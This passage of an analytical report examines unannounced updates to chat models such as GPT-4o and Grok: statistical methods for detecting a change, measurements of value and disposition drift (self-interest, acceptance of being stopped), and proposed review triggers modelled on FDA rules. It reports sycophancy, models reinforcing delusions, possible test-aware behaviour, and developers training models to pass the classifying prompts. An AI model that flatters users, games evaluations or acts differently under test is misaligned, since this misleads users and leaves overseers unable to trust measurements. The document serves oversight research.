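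A new report would also be of limited use if nobody could tell which version of the model it described. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots, and the card doesn't link that name to any of them. A regulator who suspected that an update had made a report outdated would struggle to establish which version the report covered.

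States also have more general laws that don't depend on how an update is classified. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If the states win, developers will have a strong reason to test for such behavior. But lawsuits come after the harm, and developers may not be able to use a verdict about ChatGPT in general to decide which updates need closer review.

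### Rare disasters and common harms

The case for putting capability first is strong. OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within days, but a company can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has them. Tests for dangerous abilities can take a long time and need scarce experts, so running all of them on every change to ChatGPT's tone would leave less time for the models most likely to be dangerous. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

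The size of a harm depends on how many people it reaches and how bad it is for each of them. Suppose that releasing a model without proper tests carries a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is an average of 10 deaths. If an update makes ChatGPT's advice slightly worse for 500 million people, and one in 10 million of them dies as a result, that is 50 deaths. These numbers are invented, and others could reverse the order, but they show why severity alone can't determine which updates deserve testing.

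The legal definitions leave out most harms of the second kind. Fifty deaths in fifty separate conversations would be hard to describe as a single incident, and they would involve no weapon or cyberattack. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be immediate or impossible to remedy also leaves out many of these harms. The woman with the ice-cream shop loses her savings over several months. Even if thousands of people lost their savings in the same way after an update, their losses would not meet any of these thresholds.

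Rules that covered every change of disposition would be too broad, because developers would have to report even trivial changes, such as how often a model uses emoji. A workable rule would need to pick out the shifts that matter, as proposals for behavior-based triggers aim to do. It could be added to the existing tests for catastrophic risk.

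## Measuring whether an unannounced update changed a model's values

Any rule about shifts in disposition needs someone who can measure them, and that doesn't have to be the developer. An outsider who suspects an unannounced update can try to find out whether the model has changed at all and whether its values have changed. A model can change without its values changing. For example, moving it to different servers may slightly alter its wording without affecting how it weighs honesty against pleasing the user. But if its values have changed, it must also answer some prompts differently.

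People outside the company that develops a model can now use inexpensive, sensitive tests to detect whether the model has changed at all. Measuring whether its values have changed requires more of the model's answers, and someone has to decide which answers are worse.

### Detecting that something changed

To allow for the randomness in a chat model's answers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole collections of them. Their test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. In simplified form, it then calculates:

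distance = match between two old answers + match between two new answers − 2 × match between an old and a new answer

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two old answers match in 12 places, two new ones also match in 12, and an old and a new one match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the distance each time. If random splits almost never produce a distance as large as 6, the model has probably changed.

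Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights less precisely, which saves money. Using 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, they detected these alterations at a median rate of 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code. An outsider therefore doesn't have to guess an update's subject to detect it.

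In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model) that were supposed to offer Meta's Llama models. Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could compare each endpoint's answers with those of the published model, and 11 differed measurably. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-4o's weights, so an outsider who wants to test whether an update changed it needs answers from the earlier version. Someone who didn't save any before the update can get them only if the provider still offers the old snapshot.

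This test uses many answers to estimate how likely a model is to produce each one. Some APIs return the probabilities of individual tokens, which are far more informative. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes several users' requests together. So they averaged each token's number over several requests before and after a given time, measured how much the averages had changed, and used the same shuffling method to test whether chance could explain the difference.

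This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was in xAI's Grok 4. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they counted only large jumps, so they could have missed smaller changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Almost all of the 37 suspected changes affected models with public weights, so publishing the weights doesn't guarantee that every provider will keep serving the same version.

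Many APIs don't return probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect changes without them. At its lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For some prompts, which they call border inputs, two tokens are almost tied and the model may begin with either. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then gives only one of them. They found border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping the ones that got different answers.

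Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs, with three requests for each, because a single input would cause too many false alarms. An unchanged model that picks evenly between two tokens gives the same token in all three requests with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. The chance that this happens on all five inputs is only about one in 1,000.

| Method | What the API must return | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Changes found in commercial services |
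|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities (23% of endpoints tried) | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and come from two papers by Chauvin and colleagues, which used slightly different tests. One of the eight changes in the last row matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different model with 14 billion. DeepSeek had done much the same with deepseek-coder.

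None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. Chauvin and colleagues note that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A good detector might have caught them, but it would also flag a server upgrade that made no difference to users. And a change in the most likely reply to "x" doesn't show whether the model still tells the woman with the ice-cream shop that her money will run out. Chauvin and colleagues sensibly suggest running a cheap check often and investigating properly when it detects a change.

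### Asking the same hard questions before and after

To measure values, researchers can ask both versions the same set of questions and score the answers the same way. The questions need to involve a conflict, so that the answer depends on what the model favors. The woman's request for praise would work well, with one point for each answer that includes the warning.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' values at intervals during training. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates for each topic. If a model's average for support rose from 0.30 to 0.45, the model would have drifted by 0.15 on that topic.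 Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

They trained four small open models in the two steps that OpenAI also uses, imitation followed by training on preferences or rewards. Imitation changed the models' values quickly. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its average for neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. This was a side effect, since Alpaca is meant to teach models to follow instructions.

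Further training on preferences between answers usually changed the model's values less, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues think the changes were usually smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, which leaves the model little to learn from. When they made a dataset where these answers did differ in values, this step could change the model's values too.

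An update that only adjusts rewards or preferences may still be unsafe. User ratings like those behind the April 2025 update, for example, can supply a contrast between agreeable answers and frank ones.

Bhatia and colleagues could save a copy of each model at every stage, but outsiders who test a commercial chatbot have to use whichever version the company is offering that day. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both on ChatGPT's website and through the API. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, symptoms of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user and continued each conversation for 20 turns, which produced 56 conversations and 1,120 answers. Two research assistants graded each answer for four good behaviors, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

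On the website, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behavior. GPT-4o's score was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI's documentation presents the two API model names used in the study as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, but a researcher who relied on the API would have misjudged both. Finding out how an update affects ChatGPT's users requires testing ChatGPT itself, which is slow work; the study's research assistants copied and pasted every message by hand.

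Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and report a complete reversal in its behavior. The name was an alias, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI pointed it at a new version between the tests, but a change in the servers or in the software around the model could also have caused the reversal. The main study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two graders' overall scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52), so a smaller difference could more easily have been due to chance.

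### How many answers a comparison needs

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kaplan objects that studies comparing versions of a model don't state how small a shift they could have detected. If a study can detect only large shifts and finds none, a smaller one may still have occurred. Kaplan's objection covers Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-4 snapshots, although they did check how often one snapshot's own answers disagreed. It also covers Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026), which followed changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models.

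The size of shift that a test can detect depends mainly on the number of answers. Suppose a model drops the warning about the woman's savings in 10% of its answers, and a tester wants to know whether an update has raised that to 13%. By the usual convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time. For that, the rise must be at least 2.8 times its standard error. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates, the number of answers needed from each version is:

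*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

- From 10% to 13%: 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770 answers
- From 10% to 20%: 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 200 answers

If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had asked one such question a week, even a three-point rise would have meant 15 million more answers a week without the warning.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking about the ice-cream shop 1,770 times gives a precise result, but only about ice-cream shops. Rewording the question helps less than it seems to, because a model tends to respond similarly to all the wordings. In Kaplan's experiments, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so a tester could need about 5,300 answers instead of 1,770. It is better to write more questions and ask both versions of the model the same ones, so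 that differences between easy and hard questions largely cancel out.

Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. Someone who runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changes. A second round of questions can separate most of these from real shifts, as long as the tester decides in advance to run one.

### Checking the measuring instrument

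Kaplan treats a test of dispositions like a laboratory scale, which people check for consistency and against known weights before trusting it. He tried this on two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested self-interest, meaning whether the model accepts money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 single questions tested whether it refuses harmful requests. A larger Llama model classified the answers.

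For the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as chance predicts at the 5% level. Most of this noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the classifier, so adding questions improved the measurement more than a better classifier would have.

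Kaplan calibrated the measurement using models given known amounts of bad training. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then compared each result with the same model trained only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Even after training on correct answers alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with its reasoning turned off. Kaplan hadn't planned these before-and-after comparisons, so they are less secure than his main results, but they are further evidence that harmless training data can shift a model's disposition.

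With 30 questions, the instrument could reliably detect a shift in self-interest of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on. The smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points in Llama and in Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

Kaplan also shows how an overall score can mislead. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the model with fully harmful training scored only 2.6 points lower overall than the unmodified one, well within the noise, but its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

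### How reasoning can mask a shift

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with training on correct advice only. Kaplan didn't train Llama at the two lower doses.

| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
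| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the data was harmful, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed with the harmful share, but they require access to the weights, and training on correct advice changed them too.

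A short stretch of reasoning removed most of Qwen's shift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the shift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, about a long paragraph. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, about 15 points of the shift remained, compared with 23 without any filler. He is less certain of this result.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to take effect. A third possibility is that reasoning brings all versions so close to a perfect score that the test can't detect differences between them, but this can't explain most of a 30-point gap. Kaplan found little sign that the model reached a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then hid it. At the 75% dose,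 this happened in only 6 of 349 replies.

Evaluators should test a model with reasoning on and off, and report the setting. This matters for changes like OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in January 2026. If a few hundred tokens of reasoning are enough, a moderate cut may do no harm. But turning reasoning off, or routing a message to a model that answers immediately, could expose a disposition that tests with reasoning on had missed. Because the weights would be the same, a company that looks only for retrained models wouldn't count this as a model change.

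It is too early to apply Kaplan's numbers to ChatGPT. He studied two models with 8 or 9 billion weights and changed them on purpose, mostly with a much larger amount of harmful data than a developer would be likely to include by accident. He didn't test any closed model or any provider's update, and he trained only one model for most amounts of harmful data. His main experiments also left out sycophancy. The larger model that classified the answers can miss things, though an error that affects both versions equally largely cancels when their scores are compared. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it would be a harder problem. Two other models rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, but answers to the most test-like questions didn't shift any less than the others.

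Outsiders can use much of the same method. Anyone can run a null test by asking ChatGPT the same questions twice on the same day. Outsiders can't retrain the model at known doses, but they could approximate a dose through the API with system prompts that ask for more or less agreement, like the four that Naveed and Fain wrote. If a test can't distinguish a model from the same model told to flatter users, then finding no shift after an update is very weak evidence that the model didn't change.

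### A silent update inferred from eight runs

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) claims to have detected a change OpenAI made to GPT-4o between May and June 2026. In the experiment, another model did a series of tasks using different strategies, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged the answers, and strategies it rated favorably became more likely to be used again. Liu then measured how far the preferences formed on one kind of task carried over to another. A score of zero means no carry-over, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

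Eight runs in May gave scores from 0.74 to 1.74, averaging 1.18. Eight runs in June all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

Eight runs are enough to rule out chance here, because the two sets of scores don't come close to overlapping. But the runs can't identify the cause, and there are several reasons to doubt that it was a silent update.

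The zeros are suspicious because the experiment picks strategies at random and adjusts their weights after each win or loss, so even a judge with no preferences should produce small differences between runs. Getting exactly zero every time suggests that the weights weren't changing at all, perhaps because requests to the judge had failed. Something similar may have happened in a separate analysis in Liu's paper, where GPT-4o's results showed equally weighted strategies and zero accuracy, and Liu excluded them as a data artifact.

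Liu also used a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, rather than an alias as Kirgis and colleagues did. OpenAI has promised since 2023 not to change its dated snapshots. Chauvin and colleagues tracked this snapshot's token probabilities from June to December 2025 and detected no change. That makes a silent change less likely, though it doesn't prove the snapshot stayed the same in 2026.

Liu also sent the requests through a proxy called api2d rather than straight to OpenAI. The proxy could have failed, altered the requests or passed them to a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes tests of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On one of them, the answers from what the service called GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models. A problem with the proxy is a plausible alternative explanation that Liu's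 comparison can't exclude, although these tests aren't evidence against api2d in particular.

Finally, the effect returned on June 27, when Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and again got strong scores. If OpenAI had silently changed the snapshot, either it changed it back within weeks or the two services were providing different versions. A fault in the earlier June runs is a simpler explanation. Liu calls the repeat an official replication in one passage but writes in another that nobody attempted one.

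Chishti and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from even less evidence. They ran each coding prompt three to five times on several Claude models. One function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But an unchanged model that gets something wrong one time in five will still get it right five times in a row about a third of the time.

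Liu could have settled much of the question in June by sending the same prompts to api2d and OpenAI on the same day and checking the judge's raw replies for errors. One such comparison would cost about 33 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, assuming the token count that Chauvin and colleagues report for Model Equality Testing.

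## Proposals to sort updates by their effect on behavior

Outsiders who detect a change in a model still can't tell whether the developer tested the new version. To find out how much developers disclose, Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. Using only public documents and ordinary access, they answered 29 questions about each of nine companies that offer their own models through an API. They also proposed a rule for deciding which updates need review, based on how they change the model's behavior.

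### What developers disclose

The nine companies earned an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but they record new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how existing models behave. Fewer than half of the nine record such behavior changes, though Abraham and Bucknall give the number as four in a sentence and three in the score beside it. Only two companies flag changes that are relevant to safety, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses.

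Safety results are more common, and seven of the nine publish some. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one described in the safety report. Anthropic came closest by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it had tested the final released snapshot. However, some of its scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from among several internal versions, and customers have to trust that the model they use has the same weights, system prompt and filters as the one Anthropic tested.

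Replicate, a company that hosts models, solves part of this problem by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents, and keeping old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether the deployment has changed. ChatGPT would be harder to label this way, since an answer can depend on routing and memory as well as the model, but OpenAI could at least tell users which snapshot answered them.

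Contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. One of the six, Cohere, explicitly prohibits benchmarking, even though it scores highest when inapplicable questions are excluded. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research or auditing, perhaps only if testers explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

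One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score independently, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them. A low score shows only that a company discloses little, and the company may still test its updates carefully.

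### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague legal phrases such as "substantial modification" with three triggers:

- The capability trigger applies when an update moves a model's benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly changes what it refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked before. The developer must then fully evaluate the model again.
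- The drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold. The developer must then update the model's documentation.
- The component trigger applies when the developer changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the routing or the amount of reasoning. The developer must then log the change within a set time.

Suppose a developer rewrites a system prompt. It logs the edit whatever the effect, then runs the same test prompts with the old and new versions of the system prompt. If the answers barely differ, it has nothing more to do. If they differ a lot, it also revises the documentation. If the model used to refuse 80% of the safety prompts and now refuses 60%, the developer would probably have to repeat the full evaluation.

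A developer can measure drift by comparing the embeddings of the model's old and new answers. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The developer can also count how often the model still follows a required format.

The triggers are not yet specific enough to apply. Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and refer to "a defined threshold" or "a calibrated threshold" without giving a number. They also don't say whether a developer must finish a new evaluation before releasing the update. This matters because an evaluation that started on the day OpenAI released the April 2025 update might well have finished after the rollback.

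The proposal's main strength is that it doesn't ask developers to guess whether an update is major. They would measure two of the triggers, and whoever edits a component knows about the edit. But the list of components leaves out the weights, so a retrained model that stayed below both thresholds would need no notice, even though a one-word edit to its system prompt would. Adding weights to the list would fix this.

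### Letting customers test before they switch

Chishti and colleagues propose giving more of the work to deployers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. A deployer knows its product's needs, which a provider can't fully anticipate.

In their scheme, the deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of requirements for the model, each with a measurable threshold. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of trouble a failure would cause. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract, and any violation blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format all structured data correctly and commit no security violations. Because the gate checks each group separately, an update that improves database code but introduces a security violation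 would still be blocked.

The same method could test a model's values. A company that advises small businesses could require its model to mention when a business's money will run out, and use the woman with the ice-cream shop as one of its test cases.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable from model to model, but tasks that required structured data varied more. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in unrequested data. The trial mostly compared models with different names, so it provides little evidence about unannounced updates. It does show that testing by category can find faults that an average would hide.

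They chose their thresholds by intuition, and with so few runs of each prompt, a demand for perfect formatting is weaker than it sounds.

Testing an update before adopting it is also useful only to deployers who can refuse the update. Companies that use an alias, a model name that the developer can point to a new version, may discover a failure only after that version has reached their customers. People who use ChatGPT directly can't test an update before they receive it. Deployer testing can therefore supplement the developer's review but not replace it.

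### How the FDA sorts changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on a similar question since 1997. Manufacturers of many medical devices must get clearance before selling them, through a submission called a 510(k). A binding regulation requires a new clearance for a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which isn't binding, explains how to apply this test to software.

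Even if a manufacturer changes its software to reduce a known risk, it will probably need a new clearance, because a change large enough to make a device much safer could also go wrong. Manufacturers usually don't need one for changes that only strengthen cybersecurity or only restore the device to the specifications the FDA last cleared.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to look for unintended effects, and to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. Manufacturers must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, even if they have sold several others since. Suppose a chat model omits the warning about the woman's savings in 10% of its answers, and three updates raise this to 12%, 14% and 16%. If a rise of five percentage points triggers a review, comparing each version only with the previous one will never trigger it, but comparing each with the original will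 do so at the third update.

If a manufacturer decides that a change is minor and routine testing then produces unexpected results, it should reconsider that decision. But if a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer needs clearance even when every test goes well. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have had to reconsider whether its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was minor, because testers had doubts about it.

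Manufacturers still make the first judgment about whether a change needs clearance. If they decide it doesn't, they have to document that decision, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records. This gives the person who classifies a change a reason to make a decision they can defend later.

### Plans approved in advance

Repeated clearances would be slow for software that learns from new data, so in 2022 Congress let manufacturers get approval for a series of changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI:

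- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing and testing them, including the results they must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A manufacturer that follows an approved plan doesn't need a new clearance for each change. The planned changes must be specific and testable, and stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. The law also guards against gradual drift. Another manufacturer seeking clearance based on equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

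A plan might allow a developer to retrain its chat model every month to make answers shorter and clearer. Each new version would have to include the warning about the woman's savings at least as often as a fixed reference version, within a small margin. Most style updates could then be released quickly, but any that failed this test would need a full review, even if users liked them.

Such a plan can't list every possible side effect, so it would have caught the April 2025 flattery only if someone had thought to include a test for sycophancy. A glucose monitor has a defined purpose, so its manufacturer knows roughly what to test, but people use ChatGPT for almost anything. The FDA's definition of significant harm is also less useful to AI developers than its procedures. It covers something like an injury that needs professional medical care, permanent impairment or death, so the loss of someone's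 savings wouldn't qualify.

### Four updates under the three triggers

The table applies Abraham and Bucknall's triggers to four updates. The results are estimates because the thresholds have no set values. The Grok case covers the lines that xAI added to the chatbot's published prompt over the July 4 weekend in 2025.

| Update | Component: log it | Drift: update documentation | Capability: evaluate again |
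|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, for the prompt change that Sunday | Very likely | Not for the flattery, but perhaps for its gains in math and science |
| Grok's prompt, July 2025 | Yes | Likely | Only if the safety prompts cover politics or hate speech |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time, January 2026 | Yes | Possibly | Only if scores fell far enough |
| GPT-5 Instant and distress, October 2025 | Yes, for the routing | Very likely | Likely |

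The April update is the most awkward case. Sycophancy is neither an ability nor a refusal, so the flattery reaches only the middle tier, and the developer would have to describe it in the documentation. That would still have been an improvement, because OpenAI would have had to measure how the model's answers had changed, and someone would have had to approve a sentence saying that ChatGPT now agreed with people more. But if a full evaluation happened at all, it would have been because the model had become better at math.

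The October update, which made ChatGPT better at helping people in distress, could get a stricter review than the April update, which made it flatter users. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to stop going along with delusions, among other things. If declining to confirm a delusion counts as a refusal, a large improvement would cross the same threshold as a large decline. Reviewing a large improvement is reasonable, since a model trained to notice distress might start lecturing people who are merely sad, and the FDA would treat a medical device in much the same way. But requiring a full evaluation for this update and only a revised document for April's is hard to defend.

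xAI had already published the lines it added to Grok's prompt, so it had largely met the duty to log them. But the text alone doesn't tell readers what it will do, as The New York Times found when it tested Grok with different prompts. The old instructions that a software update added to Grok's prompt that week would have been harder still to log, because xAI hadn't meant to add them.

The reasoning-time cut fits the component trigger best, since Abraham and Bucknall list the amount of computation a model uses to answer. OpenAI would have had to log its deliberate cut within the set time instead of 25 days later. A useful log would also include the size of the cut, which OpenAI left out of its notice, where it warned that thinking times aren't comparable between models. OpenAI lowered the Extended setting by mistake, so a deadline wouldn't have helped until someone noticed. If less reasoning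 had lowered the model's test scores enough, the capability trigger would have required a full evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities, even though the model had become weaker.

These results suggest adding a fourth condition, which could send an update to full review if it shifts the model's behavior past a threshold on a short list of important conflicts, such as telling the truth versus pleasing the user. The April update would then reach the top tier because of the flattery. A separate condition could limit tests for dangerous abilities to updates that might have increased those abilities.

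### Delay, notices and training to the test

A stricter review could delay an urgent fix. If a model is encouraging people to stop taking their medication, every day the fix waits for approval leaves users worse off. The FDA's exception for restoring a cleared version would address much of this problem, because a developer could always return to the last version that had passed review. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 would have qualified if GG, the version it restored, had passed such a review. The earlier prompt edit would not have qualified, because it was a new change meant to reduce a known risk.

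Rollback doesn't help when the old version has the same fault, as it did before the October 2025 update. In such cases, a developer could release the fix at once and finish the full evaluation by a deadline. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it published figures for the retrained GPT-5 Instant 24 days after the release began. A developer could abuse this exception by labeling any update it wants to release quickly as a safety fix. Requiring a named person to state what harm the update addresses, and publishing that statement with the update, would make this harder.

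The component trigger could also produce too many notices. A company may edit prompts and adjust filters constantly, and a user who gets a message about each edit will soon ignore them all. Measured triggers would also add false alarms, and the number would grow with each disposition a developer tests.

Developers could publish the log as a machine-readable changelog rather than send a message about every change. Researchers and deployers could subscribe to it and select the entries they want. Only two of the nine companies in the scorecard offered such a changelog. Ordinary users would hear only about changes in the top two tiers. Repeating a test with new questions would remove most of the false alarms. Each entry would usually need only the date, the component and the measured effect. It could leave out how a filter works, since that could help people get around it.

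Training to the test is harder to prevent. Once a developer knows which prompts decide how an update is classified, it can train the model to answer those prompts well while the model's behavior changes on other prompts. This can happen without intent to cheat, for example when a developer uses sycophancy scores as a reward signal, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, and concede that neither would eliminate the problem. Changing the prompts also makes it harder to compare scores from different years. Testers can address this by running the new prompts on both the old and new versions, but only if the developer has kept the old version running. Storing old versions, as Replicate does, would therefore help testers even if nobody doubted which model a provider was serving.

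These proposals would cost developers money and limit their freedom to change models quietly. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist, and point out that makers of aircraft and drugs already work under similar rules. However, those industries release new versions much less often. The cost seems easiest to justify for automated tests that run on every update and hardest for long evaluations by scarce experts, which is a good reason to keep the top tier small.

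### Which dispositions matter

Testing can't answer the objection that somebody has to choose what to test. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their triggers depend on value judgments about which behaviors matter, and they don't try to settle those judgments.

A general measure of drift doesn't solve the problem of deciding which changes matter. Suppose 2% of the prompts in a large test set involve a conflict between honesty and pleasing the user, and an update changes the model's choice in a quarter of those. That changes the substance of only 0.5% of all answers, while an update that adds emoji might alter 60%. The drift score would probably be higher for the emoji update, even though the first update is more likely to lead to serious harm, such as a user losing their savings.

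A developer could give more weight to prompts that involve conflicts, but it would have to choose which conflicts to include. Almost everyone would include a person who has stopped taking medication. People would disagree more about whether a model should volunteer a moral objection, or how readily it should criticize a religious belief. A short list will miss some important shifts, while a long one will make developers spend much of their time reviewing changes that few people care about.

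Deciding which behavior changes matter is difficult, but developers already do it whenever they choose what to test before a release. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025 also reflected such a judgment. A published list would let other people dispute these judgments before an update goes wrong.

### Who should approve a significant change

A developer's staff know the most about an update and can decide quickly. They also work for a company that wants to release it.

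OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the public exercise behind the September 2025 revision of the Model Spec, in which people ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI also had reasoning models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time on average.

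Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That suggests it would be fairly easy to agree on a test for the warning about the woman's savings, and much harder for Grok's politics. However, the 80% figure may somewhat overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with participants.

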